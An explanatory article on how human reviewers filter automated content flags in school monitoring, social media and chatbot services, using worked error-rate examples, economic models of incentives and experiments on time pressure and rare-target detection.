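# Human review of automated content flags: how reviewers' discretion, managers' opinions and pay shape what reaches decision-makers

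## How an automated flag reaches someone who can act on it

Schools, social media platforms and chatbot companies run software that scans what people write, upload and send. A program called a classifier flags items that may be harmful or against the rules. In many of these systems, a human reviewer then looks at each flagged item and either dismisses it, so that nobody further along sees it, or escalates it to the next level. Escalated items can eventually reach a decision-maker, who can call a parent, close an account or send an officer to someone's home.

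Many flags never reach a human reviewer. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and that automated detection accounted for over 97% of the removals. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), its software may also remove a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain, while less certain posts go to people. Software has therefore already handled many of the easy cases before reviewers see the rest.

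### One message, from scan to phone call

Suppose a fourteen-year-old uses a school account to write to a friend, "I'm going to kill Jonah on Friday." The two have been talking about a chess tournament, and Jonah is the student's opponent on Friday. The school district pays a company to scan student accounts. The steps below are close to the procedure in the *Student Trust and Privacy Center* of Gaggle, an American company that sells this kind of monitoring to school districts.

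The software scans the message along with emails, documents and calendar entries. It flags the message for the word "kill" and adds it to a queue for review, without any human decision. If the student had written "I'm going to beat Jonah on Friday", the software might not have flagged it, and no reviewer would have seen it.

A first reviewer opens the flagged message, sees the surrounding text but not the student's name, and decides whether the flag is a mistake. A reviewer who reads far enough up the chat finds the mention of the tournament and dismisses the message without alerting the school. A product sheet from iboss (2023), a web-filtering company that sends its alerts to Gaggle's reviewers, includes the category "Curriculum-related search (no action needed)" for one kind of harmless item.

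After 30 days, Gaggle deletes data on items that show no threat, but the reviewer's label can be kept for longer. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) explained that its reviewers label items as concerning or not relevant, and that it trains its software on those labels with the identifying details removed. An average training set held 45 million items, and a new version of the software came out every four to eight weeks. A wrong dismissal can therefore hide one case and also train the software to miss similar ones.

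If the first reviewer is worried, a second one reads the message and its context again and decides what kind of concern it is and how urgent. If the second reviewer finds the tournament, the matter could still end there. Otherwise Gaggle contacts the school. The company told the senators that its most senior reviewers see the student's name only at this point.

The decision-maker is a principal, a counsellor or another contact the district has chosen. Gaggle emails this person about worrying but non-urgent items and phones about immediate threats. It asks the police for a welfare check only if three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger. The principal may know both students and the chess club, and can clear up the matter by asking.

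The principal cannot see the messages that reviewers dismissed. If a message that reaches the school is harmless, the school finds out within a day or so, but it learns of a real threat that a reviewer dismissed only if something happens later. Checks inside the company can have the same gap. Gaggle's letter mentions supervisors who regularly review alerts, but reviewing alerts can catch only needless ones, not cases that never became alerts.

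In other settings, different people make the decision. On social media, reviewers can often remove a post themselves, and specialists on the platform's operations or policy staff decide hard cases. A US company that finds suspected child sexual abuse material reports the file to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a national clearing house, which passes the report to a police investigator who decides how to act on it. With chatbot conversations, company staff decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police, and an officer then decides what to do about the tip.

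OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets the threshold for telling the police at an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The company made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but published no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Without knowing how many conversations reviewers looked at and dropped, we can't tell whether the filtering was strict or lax.

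### How software flags, and why it flags too much

The simplest classifier is a list of keywords. It flags any item that contains a listed word, so if "kill" is on the list, it flags a chess player's message, an essay on the Battle of the Somme and a real threat. It misses threats that use none of the listed words. Gaggle adds new filters when a district reports local slang.

Hash-matching software computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from an image or video and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already identified as abusive. It works well for known images but can't detect new ones. OpenAI lists hash-matching among its tools, along with blocklists and trained models.

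A trained model, a program that has learned from labeled examples, can detect a threat that contains no word on a keyword list. It usually gives each item a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers a flag. With a low threshold, the software catches more of the harmful items but also flags many harmless ones.

Operators have a good reason to set the threshold for flagging low. A harmless item takes a reviewer seconds to check, but if the software misses a message from a suicidal student, no reviewer can correct the error, because reviewers see only flagged items. Gaggle told the senators that the goal is "to find as many of these concerning incidents as possible", with reviewers there to stop mistakes before they reach a school. There are many such mistakes. In its blog post *Unlocking Student Safety*, Gaggle said that under 3% of flagged content had led to an alert so far that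 school year, and gave "Hit me with the next question" as an example of a phrase that software might flag.

A false alarm is a harmless item that the software flags or a reviewer escalates. A missed case is a harmful item that is never flagged, or is flagged and then dismissed. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, the share of harmful items among everything the software scans. For example, if 10 of 100,000 messages are harmful, the base rate is one in 10,000. A good classifier might catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag only 500 of the 99,990 harmless messages, or about one in 200. Reviewers would then receive 509 messages, of which 9 are harmful.

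The precision of the flags is the share of flagged items that are really harmful, here a little under 2%. Low precision is expected when harmful items are rare. Reviewers can do nothing about the tenth message, because it never reached them. Gaggle's figure of under 3% measures what reviewers chose to send on, so it would equal the precision only if the reviewers were always right.

### Queues

A flagged item waits in a queue before a reviewer first sees it, and the queue's order largely determines which items are seen in time. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe the queues at Facebook, where they built a tool to simulate the review operation. Each queue holds similar items, such as suspected hate speech from one region. Software routes items by language, region and suspected violation, and each reviewer's "skills" set which queues they may work on. An item gets moved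 between queues if no available reviewer can read its language.

By 2020 Facebook had stopped reviewing reports simply in the order they arrived. Meta, its parent company, now ranks items by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) explains that when a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue and assigns them the item in it with the highest "review value". Makhijani and colleagues describe that value as the harm a review would prevent, weighed against the time and effort it would take. An item that takes ten minutes to review therefore ranks below an equally harmful one that takes ten seconds.

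All such rankings have to use a predicted probability, because nobody knows whether an item breaks the rules until a person has reviewed it, as *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out. Say a post has a 10% chance of breaking the rules and will get 50,000 views before anyone reviews it. It counts as 5,000 predicted harmful views, so it goes ahead of a near-certain violation that 1,000 people will see. Only one person will see the chess message, so ranking by views would put it last. School monitoring therefore needs some measure of urgency instead.

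Deadlines pull against ranking. For reports that need a quick answer, Makhijani and colleagues simulated this rule:

priority = probability of escalation + α × (a term that grows with waiting time)

Raising the weight α reduced the number of items that overran their deadline, but items that needed escalating waited longer. Dividing reviewers' time between queues involves a similar tradeoff. If reviewers always take from the most important queue, they may never reach a lesser one. Giving each queue a fixed share of their time avoids this, but some of that time then goes to less important items while urgent ones wait.

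Waiting times also climb steeply as reviewers approach full capacity, and until someone reads an item, the effect is the same as if it had been dismissed. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas raised the share of their working time spent on reviews from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from arrival to decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. Chatbot companies have queues too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it has to read.

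### Who employs the reviewers

Some reviewers are employees of the company whose flags they review. Others work on short contracts or for an outsourcing firm that supplies them to the platform. These contract reviewers are used in school monitoring as well as social media. *Beyond the Classroom*, from a Northwestern University law journal, reports that Gaggle has been criticised for relying on low-paid contract reviewers.

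Foxglove's *What is a content moderator?* says that most of Facebook's reviewers work for outside firms such as Accenture, Covalen and Sama, and generally have worse pay, conditions and mental health support than the platform's own employees. Foxglove campaigns for the reviewers, so its account of conditions is partisan, but the outsourcing itself is not in dispute; Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) also names Accenture as a supplier. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do this work, many of them in low-wage countries. Meta has said it has about 15,000 reviewers, and TikTok has said it has more than 40,000.

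When a platform outsources review, it writes the content rules, but the outsourcing firm hires, pays and supervises the reviewers. A reviewer who is unsure what a rule means may have to ask a supervisor who had no part in writing it. Meta (2026) plans to rely less on outside firms over the next few years as AI does more of the reviewing, though it says people will keep a key role in reports to the police and in appeals over disabled accounts.

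### What "discretion" can mean

When people say reviewers have discretion, they may mean quite different things. Sometimes they mean that reviewers judge facts, such as whether the student was talking about chess. That question has a true answer even if the reviewer doesn't find it, and more context makes it easier to find. Some questions of fact take only a glance. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of an image that contains adult nudity.

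Two reviewers can agree on every fact and still disagree about how to apply a vague rule. Meta mentions racial slurs, which one person uses as an insult and another as a form of self-empowerment. Or suppose that the chess player has fallen out with Jonah and half means it. If the rule doesn't settle whether that is a threat, the decision depends on the opinion of the reviewer or a manager. A manager who overrules the reviewer has more authority, but not necessarily a better interpretation of the rule. OpenAI deliberately keeps its criteria for police referrals flexible, reasoning that a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. This lets reviewers act on cases that a checklist would miss, but it also makes the outcome depend more on who reviews the case.

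Reviewers also choose how much time and attention to give an item. Makhijani and colleagues note that a decision at Facebook can take from a few seconds to many minutes. The volunteers who run Reddit's discussion groups can also choose what to look at first. Some of those in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) worked through the queue in order, while others began with reports from people, or with posts that a filter might have removed by mistake. A paid reviewer who is shown whatever the system ranks highest cannot choose the order, but can still decide how long to look at each item. An item quota, the number of items a reviewer is expected to decide in an hour or a day, limits that freedom.

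This last kind of discretion is easy to overlook, even for the reviewer using it, because a reviewer can stop reading without deciding to. Mathematical models also tend to omit it. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* describes a model in which a reviewer who opens an item sees its true severity. For the message about Jonah, that holds only if the reviewer scrolls up to the part about the tournament.

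## What theory predicts when people filter a machine's flags

Economists and psychologists have modeled how fallible people sort good items from bad ones, and how pay and blame affect their judgments. Nobody built these models for content review, and some of their assumptions fit it badly, but we can still use them to calculate how a second reviewer, a shared mistake or a fear of blame affects the flags that reach a decision-maker.

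### One reviewer, then two

Suppose software flags 10,000 items, of which 100 are real threats and 9,900 are harmless. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of the real cases that they escalate, and their specificity is the share of the harmless items that they dismiss. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a reviewer escalates 90 real cases. They also escalate 5% of the harmless items, which comes to 495. Only about 15% of the 585 escalated items are real, even though the reviewer got 95% of the decisions right. In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c:

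precision = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

A second reviewer of equal skill then reads the 585 items and escalates only those that also seem worrying to them. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, 81 real cases and about 25 harmless items get through, and precision rises to about 77%. Each reviewer multiplies the odds that an escalated item is real by s / (1 − c), which is 18 here. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 18 to 99 after one reviewer and reach 324 to 99 after two. But the first reviewer dismisses ten real cases and the second dismisses nine, so 19 are lost.

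Suppose next that haste cuts sensitivity to 70% at both levels and leaves specificity unchanged. Of the 100 real cases, 70 pass the first reviewer and 49 pass the second, so the number of missed cases rises from 19 to 51. Precision falls only to 66%, so to the decision-maker, who now receives 74 items instead of 106, the filter seems to work nearly as well as before. The 70% is an assumption, but whenever both levels have the same sensitivity, the share of real cases that reach the decision-maker is that sensitivity squared.

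### When both reviewers make the same mistake

Multiplying the two reviewers' rates is correct only if their mistakes are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Both may see the same excerpt of a chat, cut off just before the part about the chess tournament. They may have taken the same training course and be unfamiliar with the same slang. The second reviewer also knows that a colleague was worried enough to escalate the item. In the extreme case, the 495 harmless items would look like threats to anyone, and a second reviewer would stop none of them.

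If r is the correlation between the two reviewers' decisions on items of the same kind, and f is 1 − c, the shares that both escalate are:

real cases: s² + r × s × (1 − s)

harmless items: f² + r × f × (1 − f)

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of only 0.2, 83 real cases and 119 harmless items reach the decision-maker. That is two more real cases than if their errors were independent, but nearly five times as many false alarms, and precision drops from 77% to 41%. False alarms increase so sharply because two independent reviewers would both escalate the same harmless item only once in 400 times, so even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes adds many more. A company that multiplies its reviewers' individual error rates will therefore overestimate how many false alarms a second review removes.

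### Requiring two approvals, or only one

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways an organisation can choose between good and bad projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two people in turn approve it. If each person approves a project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p². In a polyarchy, a project that one person rejects goes to the other, and one approval is enough, so the probability is p × (2 − p). Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but reject more good ones.

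If "approve" means escalate and a "good project" is a real case, two-level review is a hierarchy. In a polyarchy, a second person would reread everything the first dismissed. In the example, this would escalate 99 of the 100 real cases, along with 965 harmless items.

Sah and Stiglitz show that whether to require two reviewers to agree before escalating a flag depends on the items they disagree about. If both reviewers read all 10,000 flags independently, they would disagree about 18 real cases and about 941 harmless items, or about 52 harmless items for each real case. Requiring agreement is better only if missing a real case is less than 52 times as bad as a false alarm. A school that would accept more than 52 needless phone calls to avoid missing one suicidal student should want someone to reread the dismissals. This assumes that the fiftieth needless call does no more harm than the first,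 which may be wrong if a principal with hundreds of alerts stops reading them.

More elaborate arrangements can reduce both kinds of error at once. Suppose two separate pairs of reviewers work as hierarchies, and an item that the first pair stops goes to the second pair. Then 96 real cases and 49 harmless items get through, so both kinds of error are less frequent than with a single reviewer. With enough such layers, screening approaches perfection, provided that each person does better than chance. Sah and Stiglitz point out that cost prevents this, since the second pair roughly doubles the number of reviews. A committee is another compromise, but *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) finds the same trade-off there, since requiring more members to agree reduces wrong approvals only by adding wrong rejections.

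| Who must escalate an item | Real cases passed | Harmless items passed | Precision | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Both of two | 81 | 25 | 77% | 19 |
| Both of two, decisions correlated at 0.2 | 83 | 119 | 41% | 17 |
| Both of two, sensitivity 70% | 49 | 25 | 66% | 51 |
| Either of two | 99 | 965 | 9% | 1 |
| Any two of three | 97 | 72 | 58% | 3 |
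| Either of two pairs | 96 | 49 | 66% | 4 |

Sah and Stiglitz assume that people pass on only a yes or a no, but a reviewer can often add a note, which may help the next person or spread the first reviewer's mistake. They also treat each person's error rates as fixed, and they leave out incentives and the time that review takes. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) puts more weight on the time and effort behind a decision, because people usually extract only part of the relevant information available to them. A reviewer who makes more effort may read the whole chat instead of one message.

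### Where a reviewer draws the line

Reviewers also affect their error rates by deciding how worrying an item must be before they escalate it. Signal detection theory treats the evidence about each item as a position on a single scale. Real cases tend to lie higher on the scale than harmless items, but the two groups overlap, so reviewers will make some errors wherever they set the threshold. If they raise it, they escalate fewer harmless items but miss more real cases, and lowering it does the reverse.

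Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with breast cancer screening. If a radiologist orders more tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might detect 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly worry 20 of 100 healthy women. If the threshold is 2%, they might detect 95 of the cancers and wrongly worry 50 of the healthy women. The radiologist reads images equally well in both cases.

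There is a formula for the best place to draw the line. A reviewer should escalate an item when evidence like this is at least S times as likely to come from a real case as from a harmless one, where

S = (harmless items / real cases) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed case)

The harm of each error includes the lost benefit of the correct decision. In the example there are 99 harmless items for each real case. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, S is 1, and the reviewer should escalate anything that looks even slightly more like a threat than like a joke. If it is only ten times as bad, S is 9.9 and the reviewer needs much stronger evidence. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) stress that setting this threshold requires the base rate as well as the harms of the two errors. The best threshold rises as real cases become rarer, and radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often,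 You Often Don't Find It* missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare.

The second reviewer should therefore use a much lower S than the first, even if each kind of mistake does the same harm at both stages. Only 5.5 harmless items reach the second reviewer for each real case, so the first reviewer's standard would be too strict.

### How blame and quotas move the line

To see how far blame can move the line, assume that the evidence for real and for harmless items follows two bell curves of equal width. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the optimal line as ln(S) / d′, measured from the midpoint between the curves, where d′ is the distance between their peaks. For a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, d′ is about 2.9 and S is about 1.7. This reviewer's line is optimal if a missed case is 58 times as bad as a false alarm.

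Suppose the company holds that view, but the reviewer gets a complaint for every false alarm and hears about only one missed case in ten. To the reviewer, a missed case is then only 5.8 times as costly as a false alarm. A reviewer who applies that ratio escalates 69 real cases and 74 harmless items, instead of 90 and 495. If reviewers at both levels do this, and their mistakes are independent, 48 real cases and less than one harmless item get through. Precision is then almost 99%, but the reviewers have screened out over half of the real cases.

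Blame can also make reviewers escalate too much. After a missed case makes the news, a reviewer might fear another miss ten times as much as the company does. That reviewer would escalate 98 real cases and 1,935 harmless items.

When reviewers are penalized for missing a quota, the effect on how readily they escalate depends on which decision takes less time. If escalating requires a form and a written explanation, it takes extra time whether or not the case is real, so reviewers who are behind will dismiss more. If they need to read a long chat before they can safely dismiss an item, but can escalate it with one click, the same quota produces more false alarms.

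Haste can also make reviewers less accurate without changing where they draw the line. In the earlier example, sensitivity fell to 70% while specificity stayed at 95%, which lowers d′ from 2.9 to 2.2. The reviewers had become worse at telling threats from jokes. Asking them to be more cautious would recover some real threats but add false alarms. They would need more time or more context to catch those threats without the extra false alarms.

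The theory assumes that a reviewer knows the base rate and uses the same threshold all day. Reviewers who never hear how their escalations ended have little chance to learn the base rate. The formula also requires a single weighting of the harms from errors, but a missed case harms a student, a false alarm may bring police to a family's home, and the reviewer risks losing a job. When a rule is vague, there may be no correct answer to measure errors against.

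### Counted speed, uncounted care

A company can easily count a reviewer's decisions, but it can't directly measure how carefully the reviewer read. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should reward in such a job. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality.

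In the model, a worker divides attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Only the total amount of attention tires the worker, so moving a minute from one task to the other costs no extra effort. The worker doesn't mind working up to a certain point, and will therefore do some work even for a fixed wage. Pay has two parts:

pay = fixed wage + a × measured output

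If a is above zero, the worker loses money for each minute spent on the unmeasured task, and so gives all their attention to the measured one. If a is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best value of a is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

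Managers measure how many items a reviewer decides, but not whether the reviewer scrolls up to find context such as the tournament. A bonus for each decision, or the threat of dismissal for missing an item quota, draws attention away from that context. Even a reviewer who works as hard as before will decide more items and read less of each.

Decisions made at a glance are not always worthless, since a glance is enough for plain nudity. Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general formula for such cases. When the count contains no random error, it reduces to:

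a = value of more speed − k × value of more care

Here k measures how much extra work on speed raises the effort that care requires. If speed and care compete for the same minutes, k is positive and the reward for speed should shrink, possibly below zero. If practice on many items made careful reading easier, k would be negative and a bonus for speed would do some good.

Their results on job design suggest addressing this by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A company could set quotas for a queue of obvious images and none for a queue of ambiguous chats. But it would have to sort the items before anyone had read them, and the message about Jonah might look obvious and end up in the queue with quotas.

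Unlike the model's pay formula, a quota sets a threshold, so a reviewer who is five items short near the end of a shift has a strong reason to rush, while one who has already met the quota has none. In the model, the fixed wage only determines how the reviewer and the employer share the gains, so raising it would not change how the reviewer divides attention. The model leaves out the possibility that better pay keeps experienced people in the job.

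### Shortcuts that become the policy

Reviewers with too many items face a problem that *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) describes among teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges. These workers are supposed to respond to each person individually, but large classes and caseloads force them to process people in groups. They develop routines and simplify their picture of the people they serve. Lipsky argues that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature or the head office intended.

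A school monitoring company might have a written rule to escalate credible threats. If its reviewers have learned to dismiss anything that resembles talk about a game, its policy in practice is to ignore threats in gaming chats, even if no manager approved that. Chang and Brewer (2022) note that Lipsky attributed this discretion to the dilemmas of the job rather than to workers' own values and preferences. Replacing the reviewers would then change little, because the new ones would face the same queue and probably find the same shortcuts. When reviewers at both levels share these shortcuts, they also miss the same kinds of threats, which makes their mistakes correlated.

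Lipsky adds that the less clear an organisation's goals are, and the less accurate its feedback, the more its workers are on their own. Processing the caseload can then become an end in itself, as it had for judges in a study of criminal courts that Lipsky cites.

Reviewers are only partly comparable to street-level officials. A parent can argue with a teacher, but a student doesn't know when a reviewer has read and dismissed their message. Software can also time a reviewer's every decision, which is harder to do with a police officer on patrol. The theory in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* is also based on observation, and it describes tendencies without predicting their size. *Street-Level Algorithms* extends the idea to platforms' software, which also fills the gaps between a written policy and actual cases. It argues that the software often makes frustrating decisions where a human official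 would not. On that view, removing reviewers' discretion leaves the classifier to fill those gaps.

### Scores that reward agreement

Companies can try to control such shortcuts with a quality score, the share of a reviewer's decisions that a checker or manager agrees with. Even if the checker is always right, this score can favor a reviewer who dismisses every flag unread. In a random sample of the 10,000 flags, that reviewer would score 99%, because 99% of the flags are harmless, while the reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would score about 95%. Swets and colleagues call the overall percentage of correct decisions "not a very useful goal" for this kind of reason. A company can avoid the problem by scoring decisions on real and harmless items separately, if it has enough real ones.

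Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that when a firm rewards workers according to a supervisor's judgment, it gives them a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion, which may be wrong. In the basic set-up, as explained in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of it, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn more than these two estimates, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own. An employee who can guess the boss's estimate therefore does best to lean towards it.

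Take a set of difficult items on which a reviewer who reads the whole chat is right 90% of the time, while a manager who reads only the flagged message is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

A reviewer who always reported what the manager would think would score 100% but be right only 80% of the time. The score would reward the reviewer for becoming less accurate. It would also reward skipping the rest of the chat, because the manager hasn't read it either.

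This depends on the manager knowing less than the reviewer. If the manager were right 95% of the time, a reviewer who learned to predict the manager would improve. Where a rule is vague, the manager's opinion may be the closest thing to a settled interpretation, so agreeing with the manager at least means similar posts get similar treatment. The damage is greatest on questions of fact that take time to answer, such as whether Jonah is a chess opponent.

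Dropping the score also removes an incentive to work. In Prendergast's model, the firm rewards agreement with the manager because someone who has read the item will usually come closer to the manager's view than someone who guesses. Prendergast finds that a firm may still do best without incentive pay, so that its workers stay honest.

### Why missed cases are hard to count

The yes-men problem would be smaller if the truth about every item came out later, but for dismissed items it usually doesn't. Researchers call such data selectively labelled, because people's past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

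Suppose a company's records show that 106 items reached schools and that 81 were real. The company can calculate its precision, about 76%, but not its sensitivity, because that requires knowing how many real cases reviewers dismissed. If there were 100 real cases, sensitivity would be 81%; if there were 1,000, it would be about 8%.

Testing reviewers on known cases may reveal little about how many threats they miss. Swets and colleagues warn that the method being tested should play no part in establishing the truth it is tested against. If a company's collection of known threats consists of items that its reviewers escalated, those reviewers will seem to miss almost nothing. Even an independent collection may contain mostly obvious cases, because those are more likely to be discovered.

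Reviewing flags differs from making bail decisions in two ways. First, a dismissed threat can still come to light if someone carries it out, although such cases are too few and too extreme to represent the rest of the dismissed threats. Second, escalating a flag can change the outcome. If a counsellor talks to a student and nothing happens afterwards, the conversation may have prevented harm or the flag may have been a false alarm, and the record can look the same in both cases.

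*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains that standard statistical corrections for biased samples often fail to recover missing outcomes, even when the data include everything the experts saw. If reviewers dismiss every threat in a gaming chat, for instance, there are no escalated threats from which to estimate the outcomes of the dismissed ones. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This could help where the experts are right, but it would also record any mistake they share as a true outcome.

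The direct solution is to have someone reread a random sample of dismissed items with more time, but real cases are so rare that the sample has to be large. In the example, two careful reviewers leave 19 real cases among 9,894 dismissals, or about one in 520. A sample of 500 would contain about one real case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To find ten, a company would have to reread about 5,200 items. A checker with 95% specificity would also wrongly pick out about 260 harmless items, which someone would then have to separate from the ten real cases.

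## Experiments on speed, rare cases and machine advice

The worked example used an assumed drop in a reviewer's sensitivity, from 90% to 70%, due to haste. Experiments can measure this effect. Most are short and use volunteers or crowd workers who have no job to lose, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size over a full shift.

### Less time to decide

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), Sultan, Tump and colleagues asked 760 Americans whether 32 news headlines were true or false. Half had no time limit. The others lost their bonus on any headline that took them more than six seconds. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it, or about one extra mistake per person. The limit was mild, since people in a pilot study with no limit had typically taken 6.9 seconds per headline.

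The researchers also separated people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones from their general readiness to call a headline true. The limit lowered their ability from 1.44 to 1.17, on a scale similar to d′, and left their readiness about the same. If a quota lowered d′ by the same proportion for the reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and specificity stayed at 95%, sensitivity would fall to about 77%. Two such reviewers in a row would then pass on 59 of 100 real cases instead of 81. The proportional drop could be quite different for threats.

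In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026), 110 people judged the accuracy of news on their own phones for two weeks. A language model had added false information to some of the headlines. On randomly chosen occasions, people had only seven seconds to read but unlimited time to answer. The reading limit raised accuracy ratings for false news by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on those for true news. The gap between the ratings for true and false news shrank by about a quarter. Time to think afterwards did not make up for hurried reading, which is a bad sign for a reviewer who has time to decide about the message to Jonah's friend but not to scroll up.

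Reviewers can judge some items at a glance. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) had 30 crowd workers sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds after seeing each one for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Accuracy suffered less with longer viewing times, the workers maintained their performance throughout, and questionnaires suggested that they preferred the shorter limits. A few photographs were hard to classify at speed, but combining several workers' answers helped to show which ones. This partly solves the problem of separating easy items from hard ones before anyone has studied them, though each item needs several quick looks.

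Radiologists' work is closer to that of reviewers, because they look through many scans for something serious that most scans don't contain. In a pilot study, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their usual speed and 12 similar ones twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at the faster speed. However, when fourteen radiologists read ninety images in batches at different speeds, they made fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace, as people working to an item quota must do all day.

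Records of ordinary work show less clearly whether haste causes errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared scans radiologists had reported wrongly with scans they had reported correctly. The 27 CT scans with errors had taken 25.8 minutes on average and the others 25.0, and X-rays showed no significant difference either. This is weak evidence that speed is harmless, because the sample was small and difficult scans both take longer and produce more mistakes, which could hide the effect of haste. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists made more errors on shifts when they read more scans, but busy shifts may also bring harder cases. An experiment can separate the effect of haste from that of difficulty by deciding at random who has to hurry.

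### Rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated baggage check. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate. In the example of 10,000 flags, 1% are real threats, and a 30% miss rate would give the same 70% sensitivity that was attributed to haste.

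*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, false alarms usually fall along with hits. People seem to want stronger evidence before they report a target, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. Wanting stronger evidence is partly sensible, since the best threshold for reporting is higher when real cases are rare. But giving up sooner leaves people with less evidence to weigh.

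Experts also show the effect in their normal work. In the mammography experiment in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half were cancers, and missed a smaller share. They may have been more alert in the test session for other reasons, but bored volunteers can't explain the misses in the clinic.

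One kind of target can also be rare in a queue where targets overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who sees notes about self-harm every day and a bomb threat once a year might be good at spotting the notes but poor at spotting the threat.

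These experiments all involved searching pictures. To test the effect on office email, Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students handle 300 messages each in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the student's group, and were most likely to succeed in the 1% group. Kaspersky, a security company, warns against relying on so small a sample, and each student in the 1% group saw only three attacks. Reviewing flags differs from both tasks because the software has already pointed to a suspicious word. The reviewer has to search only when the information needed to judge the flag is elsewhere, such as earlier in the chat.

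If the effect does carry over to flags, it weakens the case for setting a classifier's threshold very low. In the earlier example, software flagged 509 messages and caught 9 of the 10 harmful ones. A lower threshold might catch all 10 but flag 5,000 messages, so that only one flag in 500 is real, instead of about one in 57. If reviewers then find 70% of the flagged harmful messages instead of 90%, 7 reach the school instead of about 8. The 70% and 90% are invented, but they show how the whole system can miss more harmful messages even when the software catches more of them.

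Most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one change helped people find more rare targets. It added bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. Forcing people to slow down did not help, which suggests that relaxing a quota would not by itself stop reviewers from missing rare cases.

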